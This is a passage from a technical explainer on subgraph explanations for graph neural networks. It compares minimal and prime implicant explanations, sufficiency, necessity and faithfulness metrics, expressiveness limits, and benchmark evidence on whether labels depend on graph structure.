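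For rules that are not existential, the two kinds of explanation can match on positive graphs and differ on negative ones. Azzolin and colleagues mention "exactly one node is red" as a non-existential rule for which the two kinds match. In a positive graph, both consist of the one red node. In a negative graph with three red nodes and one blue node, the only minimal explanation is the blue node, which is negative on its own because it contains no red node. It is not sufficient, because adding back one red node makes the label positive. The prime implicant explanations are the three pairs of red nodes, since each pair already has too many red nodes.

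### Comparing the two kinds over all graphs

Although a minimal explanation of G may not be a prime implicant explanation of G, it is always one for some graph. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for any classifier f and label y,

⋃ ME(f, G) ⊆ ⋃ PI(f, G), with both unions taken over all G that f labels y.

Let R be a minimal explanation of f(G). The proof uses R as the model's input, and the model gives it the label y. Nothing can be added back to R, because R is now the whole graph, and every proper subgraph of R has a different label. So R is a prime implicant explanation of f(R). For example, under the isolation rule, ab is not a prime implicant explanation for the triangle, but it is one for the graph that consists of a, b and the edge between them.

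Azzolin and colleagues conclude that two classifiers with the same prime implicants must also have the same minimal explanations. This requires a short step beyond the inclusion. Every prime implicant explanation in the pool has the label y, so the minimal explanations are exactly the members of the pool that contain no smaller member. The pooled prime implicants therefore determine the pooled minimal explanations.

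In a second theorem, Azzolin and colleagues showed that the reverse is not true, since two classifiers can have the same minimal explanations on every graph that both label positive and different prime implicants on at least one such graph. Their proof uses the edge rule and the isolation rule on a triangle. Pooled across graphs, the positive prime implicants of the edge rule are all single edges, while those of the isolation rule include pairs of edges, a set of four bonds in methanol, and larger sets as the graphs grow.

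However, prime implicants do not distinguish every pair of classifiers. Suppose graphs have no features and at most 50 nodes, and two classifiers disagree only on the graph in which all 50 nodes are linked to one another. No other permitted graph contains that one, so the classifiers have the same prime implicants on every graph where their labels agree.

### Large explanations, and many of them

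An edge cover is a set of edges that touches every node. If subgraphs can drop edges freely, the prime implicant explanations of a positive graph under the isolation rule are the edge covers that would leave some node untouched if any edge were removed. Since an edge touches only two nodes, an edge cover of a graph with 100 nodes has at least 50 edges. If the nodes form a single ring, the prime implicant explanations have between 50 and 66 of its 100 edges. If one central node is linked to the other 99 and there are no other edges, the only prime implicant explanation is the entire graph. A minimal explanation has one edge in both cases.

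A graph can also have a very large number of prime implicant explanations. For example, 33 separate triangles have 99 nodes and 99 edges. Under the isolation rule, each triangle independently contributes one of three pairs of edges, which gives 3³³ (about 5.6 quadrillion) explanations of 66 edges each. Under the edge rule, the same graph has 99 explanations of one edge each. A user who sees one of the 66-edge explanations still has to work out that the edges matter because together they reach every node.

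Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue against training self-explaining GNNs to produce prime implicants on every task. For the isolation rule, the sentence "no node is isolated" is a far shorter explanation than any edge cover.

### The cost of computing them

Checking condition 2 directly takes a lot of computation. For a molecule with 30 bonds and a candidate explanation with five, it would mean running the model on every combination of the other 25 bonds. That is 33,554,432 runs, not counting combinations that also add back isolated atoms.

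A common method starts with the whole input, which is always sufficient, and tries to remove one element at a time, so it doesn't have to test every candidate. After each removal, a verifier (a program that tries to prove that the label cannot change) checks whether the rest is still sufficient. If it isn't, the method puts the element back. On the triangle under the isolation rule, the method can remove ca, but then it has to keep both ab and bc. One pass is enough because any subgraph that contains a sufficient one is itself sufficient, so an element that couldn't be removed earlier can't be removed later.

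The method needs only one check per element, but each check can be hard. A candidate fails if any combination of returning parts changes the label, so showing that it succeeds means ruling out every such combination. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP. The problem is NP-hard even for decision trees. A prime implicant explanation does not have to be the smallest sufficient one, so finding one avoids this added difficulty, but each check can still be hard.

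Existential rules are much easier if the rule is known and its motif is small. To find every triangle in a graph with 30 nodes, a program can test all 4,060 sets of three nodes. The problem becomes hard again for larger motifs. Database researchers study almost the same problem when they ask which stored facts help make a query true, where the facts correspond to edges and the query to a motif. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Decide if a Fact Is Relevant to a Query?*, note that deciding whether a fact belongs to some minimal set that makes the query true is harder than evaluating the query. A trained GNN adds a further difficulty because its rule is unknown.

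Most progress on larger networks has come from approximation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that any sufficient explanation of the small network is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* produced sufficient explanations for a ResNet, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods are intractable. These explanations guarantee the label but may include parts that an exact method would remove, so *FAME* also provides a way to measure how far an explanation could be from minimal.

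Work on graphs is at an earlier stage and mostly relies on small inputs or simple networks:

- *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* (2025) describes a search for models that predict whether a chemical reaction is feasible. The program enumerates the ways to extend a subgraph and arranges them by which contains which, so that it can look for prime implicants in that order.
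- *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) covers Simple Graph Convolution, a GNN without the non-linear steps between rounds of message passing. Its output has a closed formula, from which the method computes an explanation for a node's label and a margin that shows how safely the explanation is sufficient. One planned extension would first train a Simple Graph Convolution model to imitate another GNN, but the guarantee would then apply to the imitation.
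- *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents GNNV, a verifier for two common types of GNN. It checks whether predictions hold when node and edge features change within set limits. It does not produce explanations, and a prime implicant check would also have to cover edges that disappear altogether, but the removal method needs a tool of this sort.

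*A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses a logical condition as the explanation. Its example is a network that recommends people, and the question is whether the network recommends everyone who has at least one musician friend and not too many tuba-playing friends. A positive answer would hold for every graph, whereas a prime implicant explanation gives a guarantee only about the parts of one graph.

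In chemistry, many of the fragments that condition 2 covers, such as a carbon atom with one bond, are not stable molecules, and a chemist may not care how the model labels them. The condition could instead require the label to hold only for realistic inputs. But *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024), which studies such restrictions outside graphs, reports that they make a prime implicant explanation much harder to find.

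## Faithfulness: does the explanation contain what the prediction depends on?

A prime implicant explanation guarantees that the label stays the same when the graph changes outside the explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the label depends on the explanation. Under the edge rule, methanol's O–H bond is a prime implicant explanation, yet the label stays positive if that bond is deleted, because four others remain. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows what the prediction depends on. They commonly test this by changing the graph outside the explanation and then inside it.

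### Scoring sufficiency and necessity

Let C be the part of G outside the explanation R. In their 2025 analysis of minimal explanations, Azzolin and colleagues define two scores:

Suf(R) = exp(−E[Δ(G, G′)]), where G′ comes from a random change to C,

Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−E[Δ(G, G′)]), where G′ comes from a random change to R.

Here Δ(G, G′) is 1 if f(G) ≠ f(G′) and 0 otherwise, so E[Δ] is the probability that a random change alters the label. The changes are usually deletions of edges or nodes. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

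Faith(R) = 2 · Suf(R) · Nec(R) / (Suf(R) + Nec(R)).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score and is zero if either score is zero.

In a triangle with nodes a, b and c, the edge ab is a minimal explanation under the edge rule. No change to the other two edges can alter the label while ab remains, so E[Δ] = 0 and Suf = exp(0) = 1. Deleting ab leaves bc and ca, so the label stays positive and Nec = 1 − exp(0) = 0. The explanation is fully sufficient, but its faithfulness is zero. Azzolin and colleagues use this rule to prove that minimal explanations have zero faithfulness on some tasks. The proof applies to any graph with more than one edge.

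They also write that necessity is 1 when every change to R alters the label, but the formula gives 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, in that case. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it limits faithfulness to about 0.77, so a score of 0.6 is closer to the maximum than it appears.

The table shows how the scores change as the explanation of the triangle grows, assuming that the nodes always stay and that every non-empty set of edges in the changed part is equally likely to be deleted.

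| Explanation | Edge rule: Suf, Nec, Faith | Isolation rule: Suf, Nec, Faith |
|---|---|---|
| one edge | 1, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0, 0 |
| two edges | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.28, 0.44 |
| all three edges | 1, 0.13, 0.23 | 1, 0.44, 0.61 |

The whole triangle scores highest under both rules, so a model that maximised faithfulness would highlight all three edges either way, and its user could not tell from this graph which rule the model follows. The rules give different results for methanol. Under the isolation rule, the four bonds to hydrogen reach the maximum of 0.77, because deleting any of them isolates an atom. Under the edge rule, only the whole molecule scores above zero, at 0.06.

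### The link to prime implicants

Azzolin and colleagues connect both scores to prime implicant explanations:

- Suf(R) is at its maximum if and only if R contains a prime implicant explanation of f(G).
- Nec(R) is above zero if and only if R overlaps with every prime implicant explanation of f(G).

Both statements require that the random changes can produce every possible deletion. If R contains a prime implicant explanation, no change to C affects that explanation, so the label stays the same. Conversely, if no change to C alters the label, R is sufficient, and removing its unneeded elements leaves a prime implicant explanation.

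For necessity, suppose R misses some prime implicant explanation M entirely. Then M lies in C and keeps the label whatever happens to R, so the necessity is zero. Conversely, if no change to R alters the label, C is itself sufficient and must contain a prime implicant explanation that R misses. (The February 2025 version prints the necessity condition for prime implicants inside R only. This must be a slip, because the edge ab overlaps with the only one inside itself and still has zero necessity.)

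The lender from the previous section approves applicants who have a job and savings, or who have a co-signer. For an applicant with all three, {co-signer} is fully sufficient but has zero necessity, because the job and savings still secure approval. The set {co-signer, job} has some necessity, because an applicant left with only savings would be rejected. An explanation must therefore contain one complete cause and at least one part of every other cause to be fully sufficient and have nonzero necessity. Azzolin and colleagues describe faithful explanations as highlighting all possible causes. This is accurate when each cause is a single edge, as under the edge rule, but a faithful explanation may include only part of a larger cause.

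### One cause or all of them

Suppose a model labels a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains an NO₂ group, and a molecule has two such groups. A minimal explanation highlights only one of them, which is a correct and sufficient reason for the label. But if a chemist replaced that group to make the molecule harmless, the model would still label it mutagenic. The chemist needs to know about both groups to change the prediction. The explanation's necessity score is zero because removing the highlighted group doesn't change the label, and this indicates that the explanation has left something out.

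Deng and Shen, who designed SUNNY, argue that self-explaining models predict worse than ordinary GNNs mainly because their explanations are not both sufficient and necessary. SUNNY therefore alters its explanations during training and uses the results to make them more sufficient and more necessary. Not every self-explaining model loses accuracy, however. GSAT roughly matched a plain network in experiments by Miao and colleagues.

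Faithfulness also matters when a model is applied to data from a new source. Domain-invariant GNNs try to extract the part of the graph whose relation to the label stays the same across sources. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that even if a model extracts exactly this part, its prediction is not invariant if changes elsewhere in the graph can still alter the output. Across three such models and three versions of a motif dataset, they found that a score combining invariance and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.83 with the gap in predicted likelihood between old and new data. The combined score makes it hard to tell how much faithfulness contributed by itself.

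Minimal explanations are smaller and take less computation. In a graph of 33 separate triangles, a minimal explanation under the edge rule has one edge, while the only explanation with non-zero faithfulness has all 99. A user learns very little from an explanation that shows the entire input. Finding and checking the most faithful explanation also takes a lot of computation, as it does for prime implicants, and Azzolin and colleagues argue against always training models for either kind of explanation.

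Sufficiency alone is a poor goal, since the whole graph is always sufficient. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes tasks in which any feature is a sufficient explanation, whatever the classifier. For example, this happens when no two possible inputs share a feature, because any one feature then identifies the input and therefore its predicted label. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* argues that sufficiency and necessity may each miss features that matter to a model, and proposes a notion that unifies them.

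A prediction may also have no single correct explanation. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares minimal sufficient subsets with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. It shows that even a trivial model can have at least two correct feature-based explanations, and that sometimes neither gives a complete view of the decision. The better choice depends on the user's question. For example, pointing to one NO₂ group is enough to justify the warning but not to plan a safer molecule.

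### Different tests, different scores

The formulas for sufficiency and necessity leave open which changes to make and how to measure their effect. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed that seven existing metrics are versions of the same two formulas with different choices:

| Change to the graph | Sufficiency metric (changes C) | Necessity metric (changes R) |
|---|---|---|
| set features to zero | Unf | none |
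| set features to zero and delete all edges | Fid− | Fid+ |
| delete random edges | RFid− | RFid+ |
| multiply by the relevance scores | PS | PN |

The metrics also measure the effect differently. PS and PN record whether the label changes, Fid and RFid record the change in the predicted label's probability, and Unf compares the full set of probabilities before and after.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, switching to another set of changes can move a score across its entire range. They also measured the sufficiency of three models on Motif2, a synthetic dataset with known motifs, using two tests. The first deleted random edges from C and could also replace C with the corresponding part of another graph, while the second only deleted edges. The domain-invariant model LECI scored 81 to GSAT's 78 on the first test, but 82 to GSAT's 84 on the second. These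 gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the change of order is weak evidence on its own. The proof is stronger support for their advice to always report how a faithfulness score was computed, since otherwise a bank, for instance, could choose the test that gives its explanations the best score.

Some necessity metrics also fail to penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. For example, if a GNN labels node u₁ in a chain u₁, u₂, …, u_n after one round of message passing, only the edge between u₁ and u₂ can affect the label. An explanation with just this edge should score better than one with the whole chain, but Fid+ and PN delete the entire explanation, which cuts off u₁ in both cases. RFid+ deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so the edge that matters is equally likely to be deleted in both cases. All three metrics therefore give both explanations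 the same score.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If they delete one edge, an explanation with a single relevant edge loses it half the time if it has two edges in total, and a tenth of the time if it has ten. They set the number as a share of the average graph size in the dataset, because using a share of the explanation's own size would bring back the original problem.

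They compared the metrics on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. RFid+ rose from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100, although the explanation was three times as large. The new score fell from 54 to 34. However, a test that makes a fixed number of deletions can miss causes that substitute for one another. Under the edge rule, for example, even the whole triangle has zero necessity if the test deletes one edge at a time. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues later tested faithfulness metrics on explanations already known to be bad.

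### When only the whole graph is faithful

In the same study, an explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. For many ordinary GNNs, which have no extractor to select a subgraph first, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph.

The result applies to injective networks, which give different outputs for different inputs. Deleting any bond from methanol changes such a network's predicted probability, perhaps only from 0.9731 to 0.9730, so a strictly faithful explanation must include every bond. For a prediction about a single node, it must include every node close enough to send that node a message. The explanation therefore depends only on the input and the number of rounds of message passing. Two networks trained to predict solubility and toxicity would have the same strictly faithful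 explanation for methanol, which would give the user no information about either network.

This is a problem particularly for powerful GNNs, because injectivity lets a network distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows. But the result depends on counting even the smallest change in probability. If only a change of label counts, as in the triangle example, smaller explanations can be fully sufficient. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues accept that explanations can be smaller and more informative if users settle for ones that are "faithful enough".

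Self-explaining GNNs can avoid the problem even under the strict definition, because the classifier is supposed to receive only R. If someone deletes an edge outside R and the extractor still selects the same R, the classifier gets the same input and returns the same probability.

### Measurements on self-explaining models

An early test found that trained models often fell short of this ideal. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, P and T. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the input with learned examples called prototypes. The data were two sets of molecules and two sets of synthetic graphs with motifs, and each result was an average over five runs.

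For each graph, they gave the model only the explanation, then only the rest of the graph, and recorded how often the label changed. They repeated both tests with a random subgraph of the same size as the explanation. This baseline matters because a fragment unlike the training data may by itself change the model's label.

On molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, PIGNN-P's predicted label changed for 7% of graphs when it was given only the explanation, compared with 20% when it was given only a random subgraph. GISST did worse than the random baseline on the same molecules, with 29% against 21%. The most striking failure was PIGNN-P's on a synthetic dataset where it classified every graph correctly. Removing the explanation changed the predicted label for only 1% of graphs, while removing a random subgraph changed it for 50%.

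Christiansen and colleagues report that the explanation beat the random subgraph on sufficiency in 11 of 14 usable combinations of model and dataset, but on necessity in only 7. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. One would expect this pattern if the explanations show one adequate cause, though the theorem about minimal explanations covers only GISST among these models. Christiansen and colleagues suggest another reason for the prototype models, whose explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the model translates them into subgraphs.

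Azzolin, Longa and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture. They identified four features that stop information outside R from reaching the classifier:

- **Hard scores:** elements outside R get a score of exactly zero, so they send no messages.
- **Explanation readout:** pooling covers only the nodes in R, or weights nodes by their relevance.
- **Content features:** the classifier receives the raw node features. In the methanol example, the oxygen's vector after one round is (1, 1, 1), which reveals its carbon neighbour even if R contains only the O–H bond.
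- **Local aggregation:** nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours, and not through an extra node linked to the entire graph.

None of the models they examined had all four features by default. They added the missing ones to three self-explaining models (GSAT, GISST and RAGE) and two domain-invariant models (LECI and CIGA), then trained each version five times. The table shows some of the results on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy for LECI and CIGA is measured on data from a new source.

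| Model and dataset | Added feature | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE, blood–brain barrier | hard scores | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | hard scores | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| LECI, coloured digits | explanation readout | 26 → 58 | 48 → 58 |
| CIGA, coloured digits | content features | 23 → 13 | 36 → 49 |
| LECI, coloured digits | all that it lacked | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |
| LECI, film reviews | all that it lacked | 83 → 81 | 26 → 16 |

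Explanation readout was the most dependable change. Excluding two datasets discussed below, it raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and lowered it in one. Hard scores helped RAGE on every dataset but ruined GSAT's training on the motif tasks, where accuracy fell to about 50% even on the training data. The exact zeros in hard scores make it hard for corrections to pass back to the extractor. On coloured digits, CIGA became more faithful but less accurate, which can happen when a model relies more closely on a poor explanation.

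Even a model with all four features can be unfaithful, because the extractor uses the whole graph to choose R. Deleting an edge outside R may change the subgraph it chooses, which may in turn change the classifier's label. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues therefore suggest making the extractor more stable during training. They also expect sparsity penalties to encourage necessity, but when a graph contains several adequate causes, these penalties favour an explanation that contains only one of them and so has zero necessity.

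The changes mostly lowered faithfulness on the two hardest datasets, film reviews and a set of molecules called LBAPcore. On these datasets, the models' explanations tended to give all parts of the graph nearly equal scores, and an ordinary GNN predicted about as well as the specialised models. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues question whether such datasets are suitable for testing subgraph explanations, since a GNN may gain nothing by focusing on a small part of the graph.

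## Counting, majorities and other patterns that no small subgraph shows

A GNN may gain nothing by focusing on a small part of a graph if the label depends on the whole, for example on which node colour is more common or how many atoms a molecule has. GNNs can compute many such rules exactly, but a small subgraph cannot show how two totals compare. The expressiveness of a self-explaining GNN can therefore mean either which rules the model can compute, which is the subject of most GNN theory, or which rules its explanations can convey.

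### What a GNN can compute

The best-known limit on GNNs comes from colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test. It first colours each node by its features. In each later round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they already had the same colour and have the same number of neighbours of each colour. A standard GNN cannot distinguish nodes that always share a colour, because message passing collects the same information at each of them.

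For example, a GNN cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a graph of two separate triangles if the nodes have no features. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours that look the same as it does, so the GNN computes the same vector for all twelve nodes. It then pools six copies of that vector for each graph and gives both graphs the same label. It therefore cannot compute the rule "the graph contains a triangle", although a highlighted triangle would explain that rule very well.

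The limit can also be stated in logic. C² is first-order logic with only two variables, plus counting quantifiers such as ∃≥3 ("there exist at least three"). Colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when the same C² sentences are true of both. The star with three arms needed four variables in ordinary first-order logic, but C² can express it with two, as ∃x ∃≥3y E(x, y). Azzolin and colleagues point out that the edge rule and the isolation rule are also in C².

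More recent results describe the limits for rules that label single nodes. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, review and extend them for GNNs that sum their neighbours' vectors:

- These GNNs can compute every rule in graded modal logic, a part of C² that counts only the neighbours of the current node. They can compute no other rule that first-order logic can define.
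- They can also compute some rules that first-order logic cannot define at all, such as "this node has more red neighbours than blue ones".
- If they combine vectors with ordinary ReLU networks, which are built from straight-line pieces, they cannot test whether a node has an even number of neighbours. Everything they can compute has a definition in first-order logic extended with counting and arithmetic.

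These limits change if every node has a unique identifier, as atoms do when the features include their positions in space. Soeteman and colleagues prove that, if the network can combine vectors in any way, a GNN can then compute every rule that depends only on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance, such as whether the node belongs to a triangle.

Greater expressive power does not necessarily lead to better predictions. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) tested graph invariants, which are numbers that describe the structure of a whole graph. The full set of invariants separated 292 of 400 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart, and a subset of four separated the same number. But the subset predicted labels on real datasets less well than the full set did.

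### A majority of blue nodes

Suppose a graph has six blue nodes and four red ones, and the rule is that a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. A GNN can compute this without message passing. It assigns 1 to each blue node and −1 to each red node, adds them up to get 6 − 4 = 2, and returns the positive label because the sum is above zero. The same network is correct for graphs of any size.

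The minimal explanations are the six single blue nodes, the same as under the companion rule "there is a blue node". Under the majority rule, each has zero faithfulness because it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Adding back the four red nodes without the other blue ones makes the label negative, and deleting the single blue node leaves the label positive, with five blue nodes against four red ones.

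A prime implicant explanation must keep the label even if we add back all four red nodes and no other blue nodes. It therefore needs five of the six blue nodes, and there are six ways to choose them. The table compares the majority rule with three others that also label this graph positive.

| Rule | Minimal explanation | Prime implicant explanation | Number of prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|
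| there is a blue node | any 1 blue node | any 1 blue node | 6 |
| at least half the nodes are blue | any 1 blue node | any 4 blue nodes | 15 |
| more blue than red | any 1 blue node | any 5 blue nodes | 6 |
| at least 60% of the nodes are blue | any 1 blue node | all 6 blue nodes | 1 |

The prime implicants distinguish the four rules but do not show what the rules are. A user who sees five highlighted blue nodes might conclude that the rule is "at least five blue nodes", which has the same prime implicants on this graph. To exclude that possibility, the user would have to compare graphs with different numbers of red nodes and notice that the explanation always has one more blue node than the graph has red ones.

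The explanation also grows with the graph. If there are 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, a prime implicant needs 41 blue nodes, and there are about 2 quadrillion ways to choose them. The rule "more blue than red" is much shorter than a list of 41 nodes and applies to every graph.

Trained models have the same difficulty. In 2025 experiments by Azzolin and colleagues, GSAT and SMGNN reached 99% accuracy on a task of this kind, but the subgraphs they highlighted showed no clear pattern.

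### Other patterns

Azzolin and colleagues call a labeling rule non-topological if it does not depend on how the nodes are connected. Majorities and counts are non-topological, while some other rules depend on connections across the entire graph. The next table gives a minimal explanation for a positive graph under several such rules.

| The label is positive if … | A minimal explanation shows … | It leaves out … |
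|---|---|---|
| at least five nodes are blue | five blue nodes | that their arrangement is irrelevant |
| the graph has at most 12 nodes | any one node | the size of the graph |
| no node is red | any one node | that the graph has no red nodes |
| every red node has a blue neighbour | any one blue node | all the red nodes |
| the graph is connected | any one node | the paths between nodes |
| there is a ring of five nodes, and more blue than red | in some graphs, only the ring | the majority |

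**Thresholds.** "At least five nodes are blue" is an existential rule, so a minimal explanation is also a prime implicant, as it is for a motif. The user sees the correct number of nodes but may mistake them for a motif. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) mentions molar mass as a property that depends only on a molecule's atoms and not on its structure. If a model labels molecules positive when their molar mass is at least 28 grams per mole, for example, the minimal explanation for methanol (about 12 + 16 + 4 = 32) is the carbon and the oxygen. A chemist who saw these two atoms highlighted could easily conclude that the C–O bond matters, although the label would be the same without it.

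**Graph size and absence.** Under the size and absence rules, as with methane's missing O–H group, every part of a positive graph keeps the label, so each single node is both a minimal explanation and a prime implicant. Negative graphs have more informative explanations, which are any 13 nodes under the size rule and any one red node under the absence rule. Real benchmarks can contain size rules. Azzolin and colleagues found that the number of nodes alone predicts the labels almost perfectly in AIDS, a set of molecules tested for activity against HIV.

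**Rules about every node.** The minimal explanation for "every red node has a blue neighbour" is a lone blue node, which satisfies the rule only because there is no red node to check. It doesn't show any red node with a blue neighbour. If subgraphs can drop edges freely, a prime implicant contains one edge from each red node to a blue neighbour, so the explanation grows with the number of red nodes, like the edge covers for the isolation rule.

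**Long-range dependence.** If the rule is that a graph must be connected, a minimal explanation cannot convey it, because a single node is connected and so explains any connected graph. A prime implicant must link all the nodes, which takes 99 edges in a ring of 100 nodes. This rule also exceeds a standard GNN's expressiveness in the first sense. The model cannot compute the rule in general, since it gives the same label to the ring of six nodes, which is connected, and the two triangles, which are not.

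Other long-range rules depend on exact distances. The Wiener index, which von Moos and colleagues include among their invariants, is the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. For methanol it is 28, with all 15 pairs of atoms contributing. If a model labeled molecules positive when the index is below 30, any single atom would be a minimal explanation, because a single atom has no pairs and therefore an index of zero.

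Subgraphs can express some long-range rules. If the label depends on whether a path links a red node to a blue one, the minimal explanation is the shortest such path, which could be one edge or 50 edges long.

It is unclear how much current models use long-range information. On a set of benchmarks built to test this, graph transformers, which let distant nodes exchange information directly, appeared to do much better than message passing. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein et al., 2025) cites later work that found poorly chosen training settings had inflated the gap.

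A rule can combine a motif with a count. Suppose one requires a ring of five nodes and a blue majority, and the graph with six blue nodes and four red ones contains one such ring, with three blue nodes and two red. The ring satisfies both conditions on its own, so it is the minimal explanation, just as it would be if the model checked only for the ring. A prime implicant also includes any two of the three other blue nodes, so that its blue nodes outnumber all four red nodes in the graph. In experiments by Azzolin and colleagues with a simpler rule, which required a cycle and at least two red nodes, SMGNN gave the cycle high scores but did not highlight the red nodes.

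### How often do labels need the graph?

One reply is that these rules are mostly artificial, while many practical tasks depend on motifs. A chemist asking why a model predicts that a molecule is toxic may well be looking for a reactive group, which a subgraph shows better than a formula would. Azzolin and colleagues accept that subgraphs suit motif tasks and want to add other forms of explanation for the rest.

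The reply is only as strong as the evidence that motifs decide the labels in real datasets. Researchers can partly test this by removing the edges. If a model predicts just as well from the nodes alone, it did not need a motif to reach that accuracy.

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, ran such tests on 13 popular datasets for graph classification. They trained three standard types of GNN on the original data and on five altered versions: one with no edges, one with all possible edges, one with random edges, and two with the node features replaced. If a task needs both structure and features, models should do better when trained on the original data than on any altered version.

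Only COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks, and the molecule datasets NCI1 and MolHIV met this standard. For another five datasets, including AIDS and Proteins, the tests found no evidence that either the real structure or the real features were needed. Models did better on Enzymes with no edges, and on DD, another protein dataset, with random edges instead of the real ones.

These tests used only message-passing GNNs, so a different model might benefit from structure where these did not. Coupette and colleagues also measured how much the structures vary within each dataset, and found enough variety in DD and the two Reddit datasets to recommend keeping them with new tasks.

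*Graph Label Alignment* (2026) applies a test that takes less compute to 19 benchmarks. It compares the best trained graph model with simple classifiers that see only the node features or only the structure. On ten benchmarks, the graph model added at most two percentage points of accuracy, and on seven of those ten a simple classifier did better. Nine of the ten come from chemistry or biology. Gains of ten points or more were largely on synthetic data and on images converted to graphs. One of the simple classifiers uses structure, so a small gain shows that combining structure with features added little, but structure may still be relevant.

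Von Moos and colleagues separate these possibilities better in a study of 26 datasets. They used boosted decision trees, an older method that learns from a fixed list of numbers for each graph. On the molecular benchmark BACE, trees given only the sum of the node features did as well as trees also given neighbourhood information and graph invariants. On QM9, a set of small molecules with several chemical properties to predict, adding invariants helped a lot, so structure seems to matter there. Across three widely used collections of benchmarks, the trees with all these inputs were not significantly worse than the best published models, including GNNs and transformers.

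This last result is awkward for subgraph explanations even where structure matters, because many of the invariants are global quantities like the Wiener index, and a small subgraph cannot show that a model relies on them. However, the trees' success does not prove that the labels come from global quantities. A molecule with an NO₂ group contains at least one nitrogen and two oxygens, so atom counts can partly predict a label that depends on a motif. High accuracy is compatible with either rule, so it doesn't show which one a GNN has learned.

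Bechler-Speicher and colleagues (2025) recommend that every new benchmark come with results for models that see only unordered node features. These results would show when a dataset is a poor test of explanations based on structure, but not whether a particular GNN ignores the structure. Experiments suggest that GNNs often use structure when they should not.

In 2023, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues generated graphs with random edges and labels that depended only on the sum of the node features. The same GNN reached 97.5% accuracy without the edges and 94.5% with them. The network could have ignored the edges by setting the weights on neighbouring nodes' vectors to zero, but it did not learn to do so. The researchers also proved that, for a simple linear GNN, even unlimited training data does not guarantee a solution that ignores the graph. On test graphs with a different structure, the error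 can be 25% or more.

The majority rule shows how this happens. Suppose a GNN with one round of message passing again represents blue as 1 and red as −1. It multiplies each node's own value by w₁ and the sum of its neighbours' values by w₂, then adds up the results over all nodes. A node with d neighbours contributes its value times (w₁ + d·w₂) to the total. If every node in the training graphs has ten neighbours, all nodes in those graphs have equal influence and the model can classify every training graph correctly. But Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training then leads to w₂ = 10w₁, which makes a node's influence proportional to 1 + 10d.

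This model returns the wrong label for a graph with 60 isolated blue nodes and 40 red nodes joined in pairs. Each blue node has an influence of 1 and each red node has an influence of 11, so the red nodes outweigh the blue nodes by 440 to 60. The model has learned a vote weighted by the number of neighbours instead of a simple majority. Yet on any graph where both rules give the positive label, they have the same minimal explanations, namely any single blue node.

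## Soft, redundant and unstable relevance scores

The theorems on minimal explanations assume a hard extractor, which puts every edge either in or out of the explanation. Trained extractors usually give graded scores, like the 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 in the methanol example. To interpret such a score, a user needs to know how the classifier uses it and whether the edge would get a similar score from a second training run or a second pass through the same model.

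### Averaging over subgraphs

GSAT treats a score as the probability that an edge stays. Under this reading, the scores describe many possible subgraphs, some more likely than others, and the prediction should be the classifier's average output over all of them. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

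F(p) = Σ g(R) · ∏ p_uv · ∏ (1 − p_uv).

The sum covers every subgraph R ⊆ G, the first product covers the edges in R, and the second covers the edges outside it. g(R) is the probability the classifier gives to a label when it receives R. Together, the two products give the probability of drawing exactly R if each edge is kept or dropped independently. F is "multilinear" because it is linear in each score when the others stay fixed.

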